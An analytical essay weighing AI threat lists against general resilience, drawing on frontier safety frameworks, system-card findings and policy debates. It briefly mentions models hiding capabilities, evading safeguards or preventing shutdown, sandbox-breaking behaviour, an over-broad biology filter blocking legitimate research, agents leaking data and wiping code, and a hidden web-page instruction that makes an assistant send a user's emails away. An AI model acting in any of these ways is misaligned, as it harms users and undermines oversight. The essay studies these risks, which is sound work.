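# Open-ended hazards from general-purpose AI and the case for general resilience

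## What threat lists, safeguards and resilience are

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that, unlike a chess program, can do many different tasks, including tasks their developers did not plan for. The American company Anthropic released one such model in November 2026 under the names Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It writes software and finds security flaws in other people's software. It also finished a calculation about black holes that physicists had abandoned as too laborious, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which relays Anthropic's own account. Customers pay for this range of abilities, but it also makes it hard to predict what harm such a model might do or help somebody else to do.

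Developers and governments have mostly responded to the hazards of general-purpose AI by writing threat lists. A threat list names the hazards that a developer, regulator or government undertakes to test for and guard against, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Critics think new hazards will keep appearing faster than anyone can list them, and that societies would do better to invest in coping with shocks of any kind. Defenders reply that a few domains account for most of the catastrophic risk, so a short list is the right approach.

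A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a pathogen that somebody designs with an AI model's help. Risk also accounts for how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that one hazard has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million. Each comes to ten expected deaths a year, but a threat list limited to hazards that could kill more than a million people would omit the first.

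A hazard-specific safeguard works against one named hazard. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve agents does nothing about fraud. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some safeguards work against several hazards. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, helps against every misuse that begins with someone stealing them and running the model without a filter.

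General resilience is the capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from shocks of any kind, including kinds nobody has named. Spare hospital beds and backup power add to it because they help after an earthquake or a cyberattack as well as in an epidemic. A stockpile of one vaccine adds only specified resilience, which is resilience to a particular named shock.

### One hazard, from name to safeguard

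Most of the companies that build the strongest models publish a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks. One component they share is capability thresholds, the points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The thresholds are meant to help companies detect the ability before anyone uses it to do harm. Chemical and biological weapons are a good example to follow because Anthropic has published something about every step.

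Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, names the hazard as chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Testers need more detail than that, so the next step is a threat model, which describes how someone could use the AI model to cause the harm. The policy sets out two routes. In the first, people with a basic technical background, roughly an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make or obtain an existing kind of weapon and then deploy it. The second involves a well-funded team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that wants a new weapon. The team lacks only a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, and it uses the model in the specialist's place.

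Anthropic sets a threshold for each of two weapon categories. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold, for existing kinds of weapons, when it can "significantly help" people with basic training. It reaches the CB-2 threshold, for novel weapons, when it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Neither threshold is defined by a numerical test result.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, two months later, it ran exercises in which participants worked on research problems with the model's help, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken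 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that scores rise with each model and nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. That complaint seems fair. People at the company make the judgement, informed by the tests, so a reader who expects a threshold to be a fixed score will misread these documents.

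The last step is the safeguard. A model over the CB-1 line gets what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). When Anthropic first described its plans for them, in October 2024, they had four layers:

- controls on who gets which version of the model
- classifiers, smaller AI models that scan questions and answers as they pass and can block them
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
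- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model past its restrictions

According to Help Net Security, the November release of Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while vetted life scientists can apply for the more permissive Mythos. Most biology research is harmless, so the filter hinders legitimate work. Anthropic reports that this version blocks biology requests about 40% less often than the previous one, with equally robust protection.

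If a model crosses the CB-2 line, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more uses. It also says it will identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. The plan for the worse hazard therefore goes well beyond filtering a chatbot and already relies on people outside the company being ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version, however, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

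Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is harder to test than its biology threshold, because no laboratory exercise measures the rate of AI progress. One way to cross it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in that rate that plausibly comes from automation. A doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times more computing power and three times better algorithms, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled year brings about 9 × 9 = 81.

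Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had placed that model below the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Mowshowitz objects to the second, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

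### What is on today's lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sorts hazards into two tiers. The upper tier holds three Tracked Categories, for which the company has mature tests and working safeguards. The lower tier holds "research" categories, which include a model's ability to conceal what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. On 5 November, the company was still rating new models on the framework's scale, where "Critical" is the top level, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

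Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the new version merged two hazard domains, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and automated AI research, but otherwise changed the list of hazards little.

Two public documents are relevant alongside the companies' own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code applies only to providers of models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and specifies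 which conduct by a model counts towards that risk.

| List | Named hazards | How another hazard can get on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Through the research categories, if it meets five criteria |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains | Regular Risk Reports cover these "at a minimum" |
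| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment together with automated AI research | Google DeepMind revises the framework |
| European Commission, EU Code (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Signatories must search for further systemic risks themselves |
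| California, SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks and crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades its developer's or user's control | The legislature amends the law |

In the EU's row, "loss of control" means that AI systems act against human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Several entries in the other rows describe versions of the same risk.

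The five lists overlap heavily, but they were not drawn up independently. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and for the EU's rules. The agreement is still some evidence that these are the right hazards to list, since legislators could have added more, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears from the table.

A company may guard against a hazard that its headline framework leaves out. Cyberattack appears in every row except Anthropic's, yet Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability, and Fable's classifiers block requests to write exploits. An unlisted hazard is one missing from the threat lists in force, whether or not anybody had thought of it. An unforeseen hazard, which is rarer, is one for which no description from before it appeared has been found. Much of the debate about lists gets muddled when people confuse the two.

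When OpenAI announced the framework, it said that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria are sensible for deciding what to test first, but they exclude harms that build up slowly and could still be reversed, and harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, however bad they might turn out to be.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight numbered claims that misalignment risk is under control. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", addresses the problem of completeness. Anyone who believes that hazards are open-ended would dispute that claim first.

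### Three scales of catastrophe

All five lists are about very severe harm, but "catastrophic" can differ by a factor of millions from one writer to the next.

California's SB 53 sets the lowest threshold for catastrophe in common use. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand separate AI-run frauds costing $2 million each would not qualify, even though they total $2 billion. The definition also excludes any hazard that nobody could have foreseen, however many people it kills.

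Researchers on global catastrophes often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. That would now be over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the Californian figure.

The highest scale covers only human extinction, or a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such outcomes existential catastrophes, because they destroy humanity's whole future along with the people alive at the time.

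The companies' own thresholds fall in between. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but for novel weapons it specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is 300,000 times the number of deaths SB 53 requires, but a pandemic would have to kill more than fifty times as many people to kill a tenth of humanity.

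The choice between threat lists and general resilience depends partly on the scale of harm considered. Many different events could kill 50 people, from a poisoned water supply to a failed hospital network, and a list of four or five threats is unlikely to cover them all. Far fewer events could plausibly cause extinction, which favours a short list, and resilience could no longer include recovery because there would be no survivors. An advocate of broad resilience who is thinking of the Californian scale and an advocate of focus who is thinking of extinction may therefore not disagree at all.

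## The argument from open-ended hazards, premise by premise

Critics of threat lists often compare them to whack-a-mole, the arcade game in which a player hits one plastic mole with a mallet and another pops up from a different hole. The comparison skips several steps. Getting from "new hazards keep appearing" to "spend more on general resilience" takes five premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance the kinds of hazard that general-purpose AI will bring.
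2. Unlisted hazards carry a substantial share of catastrophic risk.
3. Hazard-specific safeguards cannot keep pace with new hazards.
4. General resilience reduces harm from hazards that nobody named.
5. Nobody can instead remove an upstream cause, meaning a condition that feeds many hazards at once.

If all five premises hold, a substantial share of effort should go to general resilience. The premises do not determine how large that share should be, which depends on what resilience costs and how well it works.

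### What fails without each premise

If somebody could write a complete list of hazards, the right response to a missing hazard would be to add it, and the case for preparing against unnamed shocks would mostly disappear. Premise 1 concerns kinds of hazard, so it doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can predict every fraud people will attempt with a chatbot, since a list can cover them all under "fraud". It doesn't follow from the gaps in today's lists either. OpenAI's criteria exclude slow and reversible harms, for example, but OpenAI could close that gap by changing the criteria.

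Even if no list of hazards is ever complete, the unlisted ones might add little risk, so the argument also needs premise 2. In an invented example, total catastrophic risk is 100 units, 2 of them from unlisted hazards. A resilience programme that halves the harm from unlisted hazards removes 1 unit, while the same money spent on safeguards that cut the listed hazards by a tenth removes 9.8. If unlisted hazards made up 40 units, resilience would remove 20 and safeguards 6. The two options break even when unlisted hazards make up about 17 units. General resilience also helps against listed hazards, as spare hospital beds do in a predicted epidemic. If the programme cut those by a twentieth as well, it would break even at about 9 units, so the argument needs only a fairly weak version of premise 2.

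In *AI alignment is not enough*, the Substack writer schonger gives a reason to think the unlisted share is large. People who see a threat coming get scared and act, so the threat that destroys humanity is likely to be one they did not see coming. But this assumes that fear leads to action. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics, which are among the most visible threats.

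The same essay gives an example that counts against the strict version of premise 3. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. New curbs, such as circuit breakers that interrupt trading, came only afterwards, but the crash was survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments can and must regulate dangerous uses of AI as they appear, though they also say the slow pace of regulation is already a problem. Late safeguards are a much bigger worry when the first incident could be a catastrophe.

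Without premise 4, the other premises give no reason to prefer resilience to anything else. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, describes cases in which premise 4 would be false. He asks whether research will turn up "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Whether instructions count as such a recipe depends partly on the surroundings in which they are used. A pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, so preparation can sometimes make a recipe harmless. But Nielsen thinks some recipes could be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have built. His clearest example, which he finds implausible, is an easy way to make a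 large black hole on Earth. He takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe is probably to suppress the research that leads to it.

Premise 5 matters because removing a shared cause would be better than preparing for its many effects. Misaligned goals are one possible shared cause. Nielsen doubts that fixing them would be enough, since a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) that perfectly obeyed its operator would still be dangerous if the operator were a doomsday cult. He thinks the danger comes from the power such a system confers. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that much work on alignment, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On this view the hazards do share a cause, but removing it means delaying or giving up the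 technology.

The five premises also leave out the condition that resilience measures must not make other hazards worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that three of their four groups of proposals, which include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. The fourth group includes releasing open models so that no single company dominates. They concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course.

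### Three conclusions from premise 1

People who agree that nobody can list AI's hazards in advance still disagree about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies should build resilience. They adopt Marchant and Stevens's comparison of four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. The first two require regulators to know the risks before deployment, which is hard with AI. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, for example, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Resilience means preparing to limit whatever damage comes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is milder, recommending more adaptation as a complement to changing the models themselves.

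The journalist Derek Thompson starts from the same ignorance and concludes that extraordinary regulation may be needed. If even a model's developers don't know what it might make possible, the government may have to stop them from selling it.

Others want to prevent these hazards at their source by halting AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Problem* that governments must do so because extinction is the default outcome. People who hold this view often add that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's methods, which is the most extreme form of premise 1.

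*Radical Optionality* gives a fourth answer. It starts from "profound uncertainty" about the capabilities and risks of transformative AI, and concludes that governments should build the capacity to govern it and keep their options open.

Premise 1 therefore settles very little by itself. The main disagreements are about whether defences would work against an unfamiliar hazard and whether anyone could enforce a restriction or a halt.

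### Thompson and the case against non-proliferation

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best pieces he has seen about AI. He accepts that earlier technologies also brought bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of safety chaos, and that economic growth and employment look normal so far. He then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. Its opponents expect a cycle in which each AI model builds a better one. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, of a 60 per cent chance that the cycle begins by 2028.

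Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute. By their account, Thompson fears AI will quickly become dangerous in many new domains because its risks are emergent and unknown even to developers. He wrote that he could understand treating AI as an abnormal technology, one that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", and then concluded that AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as implied support for such regulations, but they admit that he leaves the details vague and that they themselves came up with the measures they criticise.

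They also explain why someone might accept their economics and reject their views on safety. Their forecast of slow effects on jobs is based on the time firms take to reorganise, but an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. Their argument about misuse is based instead on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders.

In their account, an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm (such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse), and bypasses normal government (for example, through an emergency declaration). The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

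Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the best models within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by a few months at most. If somebody stole a leading model's weights, or found a much cheaper way to train one, non-proliferation would fail, and a society that had relied on it would have no other defenses ready.

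Their 2025 essay gives another reason. Where a few suppliers dominate, many applications run on the same model, so a flaw in it exposes all of them. In the 2000s, computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the restrictions to escalate as well. Stopping the spread would require curbs on open-weight models and perhaps licences for every release, and governments might soon be deciding what AI research anyone may publish. They cite precedents from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online, though the law as passed covered only those who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released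 encryption software. Courts and the executive branch later undid the export restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

The claim about bottlenecks is open to challenge, because advanced chips are physical objects and very hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor accept American export controls on them as a modest measure, but argue that the controls cannot keep dangerous capabilities scarce while open-weight models follow the leading models so closely. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the length of that gap. A few months might let defenders repair the worst software flaws, but it won't be enough to modernise every hospital's network. If the gap grew to several years, non-proliferation would look much more worthwhile.

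Narayanan and Kapoor offer the record of cybersecurity as evidence for resilience. Worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and are free to download. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading e-commerce sites. On biology, they note that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved.

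These are good reasons to think that defence can work without restricting AI companies, but they give little support to premise 4. Thompson was worried about domains nobody has thought of, and the reply mostly discusses software flaws and engineered pathogens, which are on nearly every threat list. Screening DNA orders is specified resilience, since it helps against biological attacks from any source but not against hazards from other domains.

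Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it is harder than restricting a company, which takes one decision by the executive branch. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, and the US federal government does these things poorly. They conclude that the normal process of government needs repair. A supporter of Thompson could reasonably answer that a remedy that depends on this repair might arrive after the hazard.

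### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, argues for resilience without any premise about catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published in July, Jackson (2026) considers the futures between extinction and radical abundance. He expects a steady run of "normal AI accidents", a term he adapts from Charles Perrow's work on complex technology. AI agents have already leaked sensitive data and wiped companies' code. In a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, only one in five reported mature governance for autonomous agents. Each accident may fall well short of a national catastrophe, but the combined harm from enough of them could be very large.

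The pentathlon of the title consists of five national races, including the races to develop the most advanced AI and to adopt it across the economy. Jackson borrows from Jeffrey Ding the idea that a marathon follows the sprint strategists tend to picture. In the marathon, countries and firms accumulate AI's benefits and suffer its accidents over years, and whoever gains the largest net benefit wins.

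In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up starts late but has accident costs 5 per cent lower than the leader's. He gives no figures for the benefits, so the figures here are invented. If AI earns each country 100 units a year, and accidents cost the leader 90 and the runner-up 85.5, the leader nets 10 units a year and the runner-up 14.5. A runner-up that starts three years late then overtakes the leader in total gains during the leader's tenth year. If accidents instead cost the leader 103 units a year, the leader loses 3 a year, while the runner-up, whose costs are still 5 per cent lower, gains about 2.

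The result depends heavily on accident costs being close to the benefits. If accidents cost the leader only 10 units a year, the same 5 per cent reduction saves the runner-up half a unit a year, and catching up takes more than five centuries. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in such a mild future, and he keeps costs constant for simplicity. The illustration also leaves out the cost of resilience itself. It is therefore a strong argument for resilience only if AI accidents become very expensive.

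A firm may also hesitate to invest in resilience if its neighbours' failures can still bring it down. Jackson acknowledges this weakest-link problem, which infrastructure scholars raised after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggests that businesses collaborate or that government take the lead. Competition alone might therefore produce too little resilience, especially in the worst scenarios, where accidents spread most.

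Jackson also points out that most resilience measures work without anyone knowing what caused the trouble, which bears more directly on unnamed hazards. A person who keeps some money in an account that no AI agent can reach can still pay the bills, whether a criminal or a confused agent emptied the main account. Jackson says prevention will not be enough, but adds that he is not arguing against it.

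### Narrow restrictions and the "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, objects to a different kind of broad measure. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he says that safety restrictions should be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", rather than broad and based on hypothetical risks. His main worry is concentrated power. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies might reduce misuse, but it would also give them an advantage over everyone else.

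Yet Barak guesses that if the arrival of AI as capable as people goes badly, it will be through a "hot mess", in which many harms combine and no single cause stands out. He doesn't expect disaster to come from a risk that anyone is measuring. The hot mess is the catch-all among his families of bad outcomes, which also include misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. His example begins with job losses and public anger. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. Frontier AI is confined to laboratories and national security agencies, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

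Testing for each measurable risk would miss most of that sequence. Barak's position is still consistent, because he requires measurability only for restrictions. He also wants stronger cybersecurity, better monitoring of DNA synthesis, more capable oversight bodies and a wide distribution of AI's economic gains. He sees models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as one way to gain time for such defences. In his example, the sweeping restriction is itself one of the steps towards war. That is a reason for caution about Thompson's conclusion, but it does not weaken the case for general resilience.

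Barak prefers narrow measures, but he takes the proposal to stop seriously. He thinks the best reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and their response to AI may be slow too. A pause would also be hard to verify, since a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. He still wants to keep a verified pause as an option.

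## What it means for hazards to be open-ended

Premise 1 is that general-purpose AI will keep producing new kinds of hazard, however long people spend listing them. This is a stronger claim than that a threat list is incomplete, which may be true only because its writers haven't finished it. Research on AI systems that make discoveries offers a useful definition of a system of this kind. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended to an observer when the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. They work at Google DeepMind and want AI to have this property, because they think no AI could be superhuman without it.

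The definition also applies to hazards. The system is AI together with everyone who uses it, its products are hazards in the order they appear, and the observer is whoever writes the threat lists. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting a hazard that appears at time T, using only what had happened by time t.

- Hazards are novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ whose hazard is harder to predict: L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
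- Hazards are learnable if a longer record helps: for any t′ between t and T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Suppose a regulator in 2026 can predict the hazards of 2028 with an error of 4 on a ten-point scale, and those of 2031 with an error of 7. The hazards are novel only if the error keeps rising for later years. If three more years of incidents bring the error for 2031 down to 5, the hazards are learnable too. Strict learnability requires every extra observation to reduce the error, but Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which an extra observation is merely unlikely to increase it.

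They use a television that shows only random static to explain why a system must meet both conditions. The viewer soon learns that the dots are random, and after that nothing on the screen gets harder to predict. If somebody keeps switching to channels with unrelated random patterns, the surprises continue, but the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Neither television is open-ended. If AI hazards resembled plain static, people listing them would eventually finish. If they resembled the changing channels, a list would still protect against repeats, but studying past incidents would give no warning of new ones.

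Premise 1 requires only novelty. Learnability is a reason to keep lists of hazards, since it means people who study each hazard get better at anticipating later ones. Someone can therefore agree that AI hazards are open-ended in the full sense, both novel and learnable, and still think the lists are well worth updating.

Whether a hazard is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse and an engineering student would both find the designs new, but only the student would learn from them. An alien with far greater knowledge would find nothing new. Similarly, a hazard that startles a legislator may be routine to a security engineer. If the observer is a typical list writer, premise 1 is easy to satisfy, but the remedy may just be to consult more specialists. The whack-a-mole argument is much stronger if the premise holds for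 an observer who knows everything that specialists collectively know, but that is harder to show.

Policymakers do not need to know whether new kinds of AI hazard will keep appearing forever. Google DeepMind's AdA agent learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended over that month only. If new kinds of AI hazard keep appearing for the next twenty years, today's lists will stay incomplete for as long as most current policies last, even if the total number of kinds is finite.

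A system that finds sophisticated strategies can still miss simple ones. AlphaZero, an AI program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, kept finding strategies that were new to experts. Researchers later searched for ways to beat reimplementations of it and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Likewise, people could find many sophisticated hazards and still miss simple ones.

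### New capabilities, new uses and new interactions

New hazards can appear because AI systems gain abilities, people find new uses for them, or the systems interact.

In *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung before the EU passed its AI Act, Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert explain that more capable models take on more complex tasks in a wider range of settings, often ones that people understand less well. Hughes and colleagues expect the open-ended systems they hope for to be "increasingly unpredictable by design". But unpredictability need not be hazardous. A system that proved one surprising theorem after another would be open-ended for mathematicians and might never hurt anyone. New abilities support premise 1 only if some of them are dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not.

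New hazards can also arise without any change to the model. Maham and Küspert mention an experiment in which a user took an AI agent that its developer had built to pursue goals in general and gave it the aim to "destroy humanity". They expected people to build potentially thousands of applications on the few existing models, in fields from healthcare to finance. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but not the uses that customers have yet to invent. A model and the millions of people who keep thinking up uses for it may therefore be open-ended together. Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended, but they were judging the model by itself.

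Interactions are the hardest of the three to test for. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other risky technologies. He called a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see as they happen. He called it tightly coupled when each step triggers the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

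Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled would occasionally have accidents no matter what their operators did. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Complexity therefore bears most directly on premise 1, while tight coupling makes unexpected events harder to contain.

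AI agents that trade, negotiate or write software with one another could well have both. Among 100 agents there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and a developer that tests each agent alone tests none of these pairs. Hughes and colleagues warn that people and AI could together cause unforeseen problems even if every part of the system were safe. They suspect that such problems may be unavoidable but solvable once they arise, and want safety measures that adapt and grow stronger with each failure. This is close to the case for resilience, although it assumes that someone will still be able to learn from the first failure.

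### New kinds and new instances

Whether Three Mile Island was a new kind of accident depends on how specific the description is. Engineers had long guarded against the general hazard, a loss of cooling water, but the operators' training had not prepared them for the specific combination of a stuck valve and a misleading light.

The debate about AI has the same ambiguity. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page sends its owner's emails to a stranger. A company with "cyber" on its threat list can claim to have listed the hazard, even if none of its safeguards would have stopped the attack. A critic who counts every new trick as a new kind of hazard can claim that the list failed again, even if a small change to an existing filter would have stopped it. Premise 1 is therefore almost impossible to confirm if the categories are broad, and almost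 impossible to refute if they are narrow.

Maham and Küspert call the hazards of general-purpose AI unpredictable, yet their map sorts these hazards into nine risks. One of the nine, "accidents", covers unexpected failures during development or deployment. Including unexpected failures makes the map complete by definition, but that category is too broad for anyone to design a safeguard from it.

For this debate, it is reasonable to count two hazards as the same kind if the same hazard-specific safeguard works against both. If a bank phones customers on a known number before making any large transfer, then fraud by email and fraud by cloned voice are largely one kind, because the call stops both. A computer worm and an engineered virus are different kinds, because a software patch works only against the worm. The rule has to exclude general resilience measures such as backup power, which help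 in almost any emergency and would make nearly all hazards count as one kind.

By this rule, premise 1 means that over the coming decades AI will keep producing hazards that existing hazard-specific safeguards do not stop and that specialists could not have described beforehand, even using everything known at the time.

### Categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository

If hazards came in a limited number of kinds, people who kept collecting them would eventually stop needing new categories. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the largest such collection. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) describes how they gather published classifications of AI risks, copy out each risk and sort the results by type of harm.

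The first release of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, held about 770 entries from 43 documents, in seven domains with 23 subdomains. Version 4, released in December 2025 and still the latest on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index in August 2026, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The number of entries more than doubled, but the repository kept the same number of domains and added only one subdomain, which covers risks from interactions between AI agents. A law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, links this addition to recent research on how agents interact. Perrow described much the same problem in other technologies four decades earlier.

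The categories levelled off while the entries kept growing, but this is only weak evidence against premise 1, mainly because of how the team built the categories. They started from a 2022 classification of language-model risks with six areas, tried to place their entries in it, and revised it until every relevant entry fitted. The entries that most often failed to fit concerned safety failures in AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or poor governance. Once the categories covered such broad subjects, almost any later entry would fit. For example, one subdomain covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so a computer worm and a nerve agent count as the same kind of risk.

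The team also left out documents about a single sector or category of risk, where narrow new kinds of risk would probably show up first. One researcher coded each entry, and the team has not yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories to emerge where their domains meet, for example when developers combine language models with robots.

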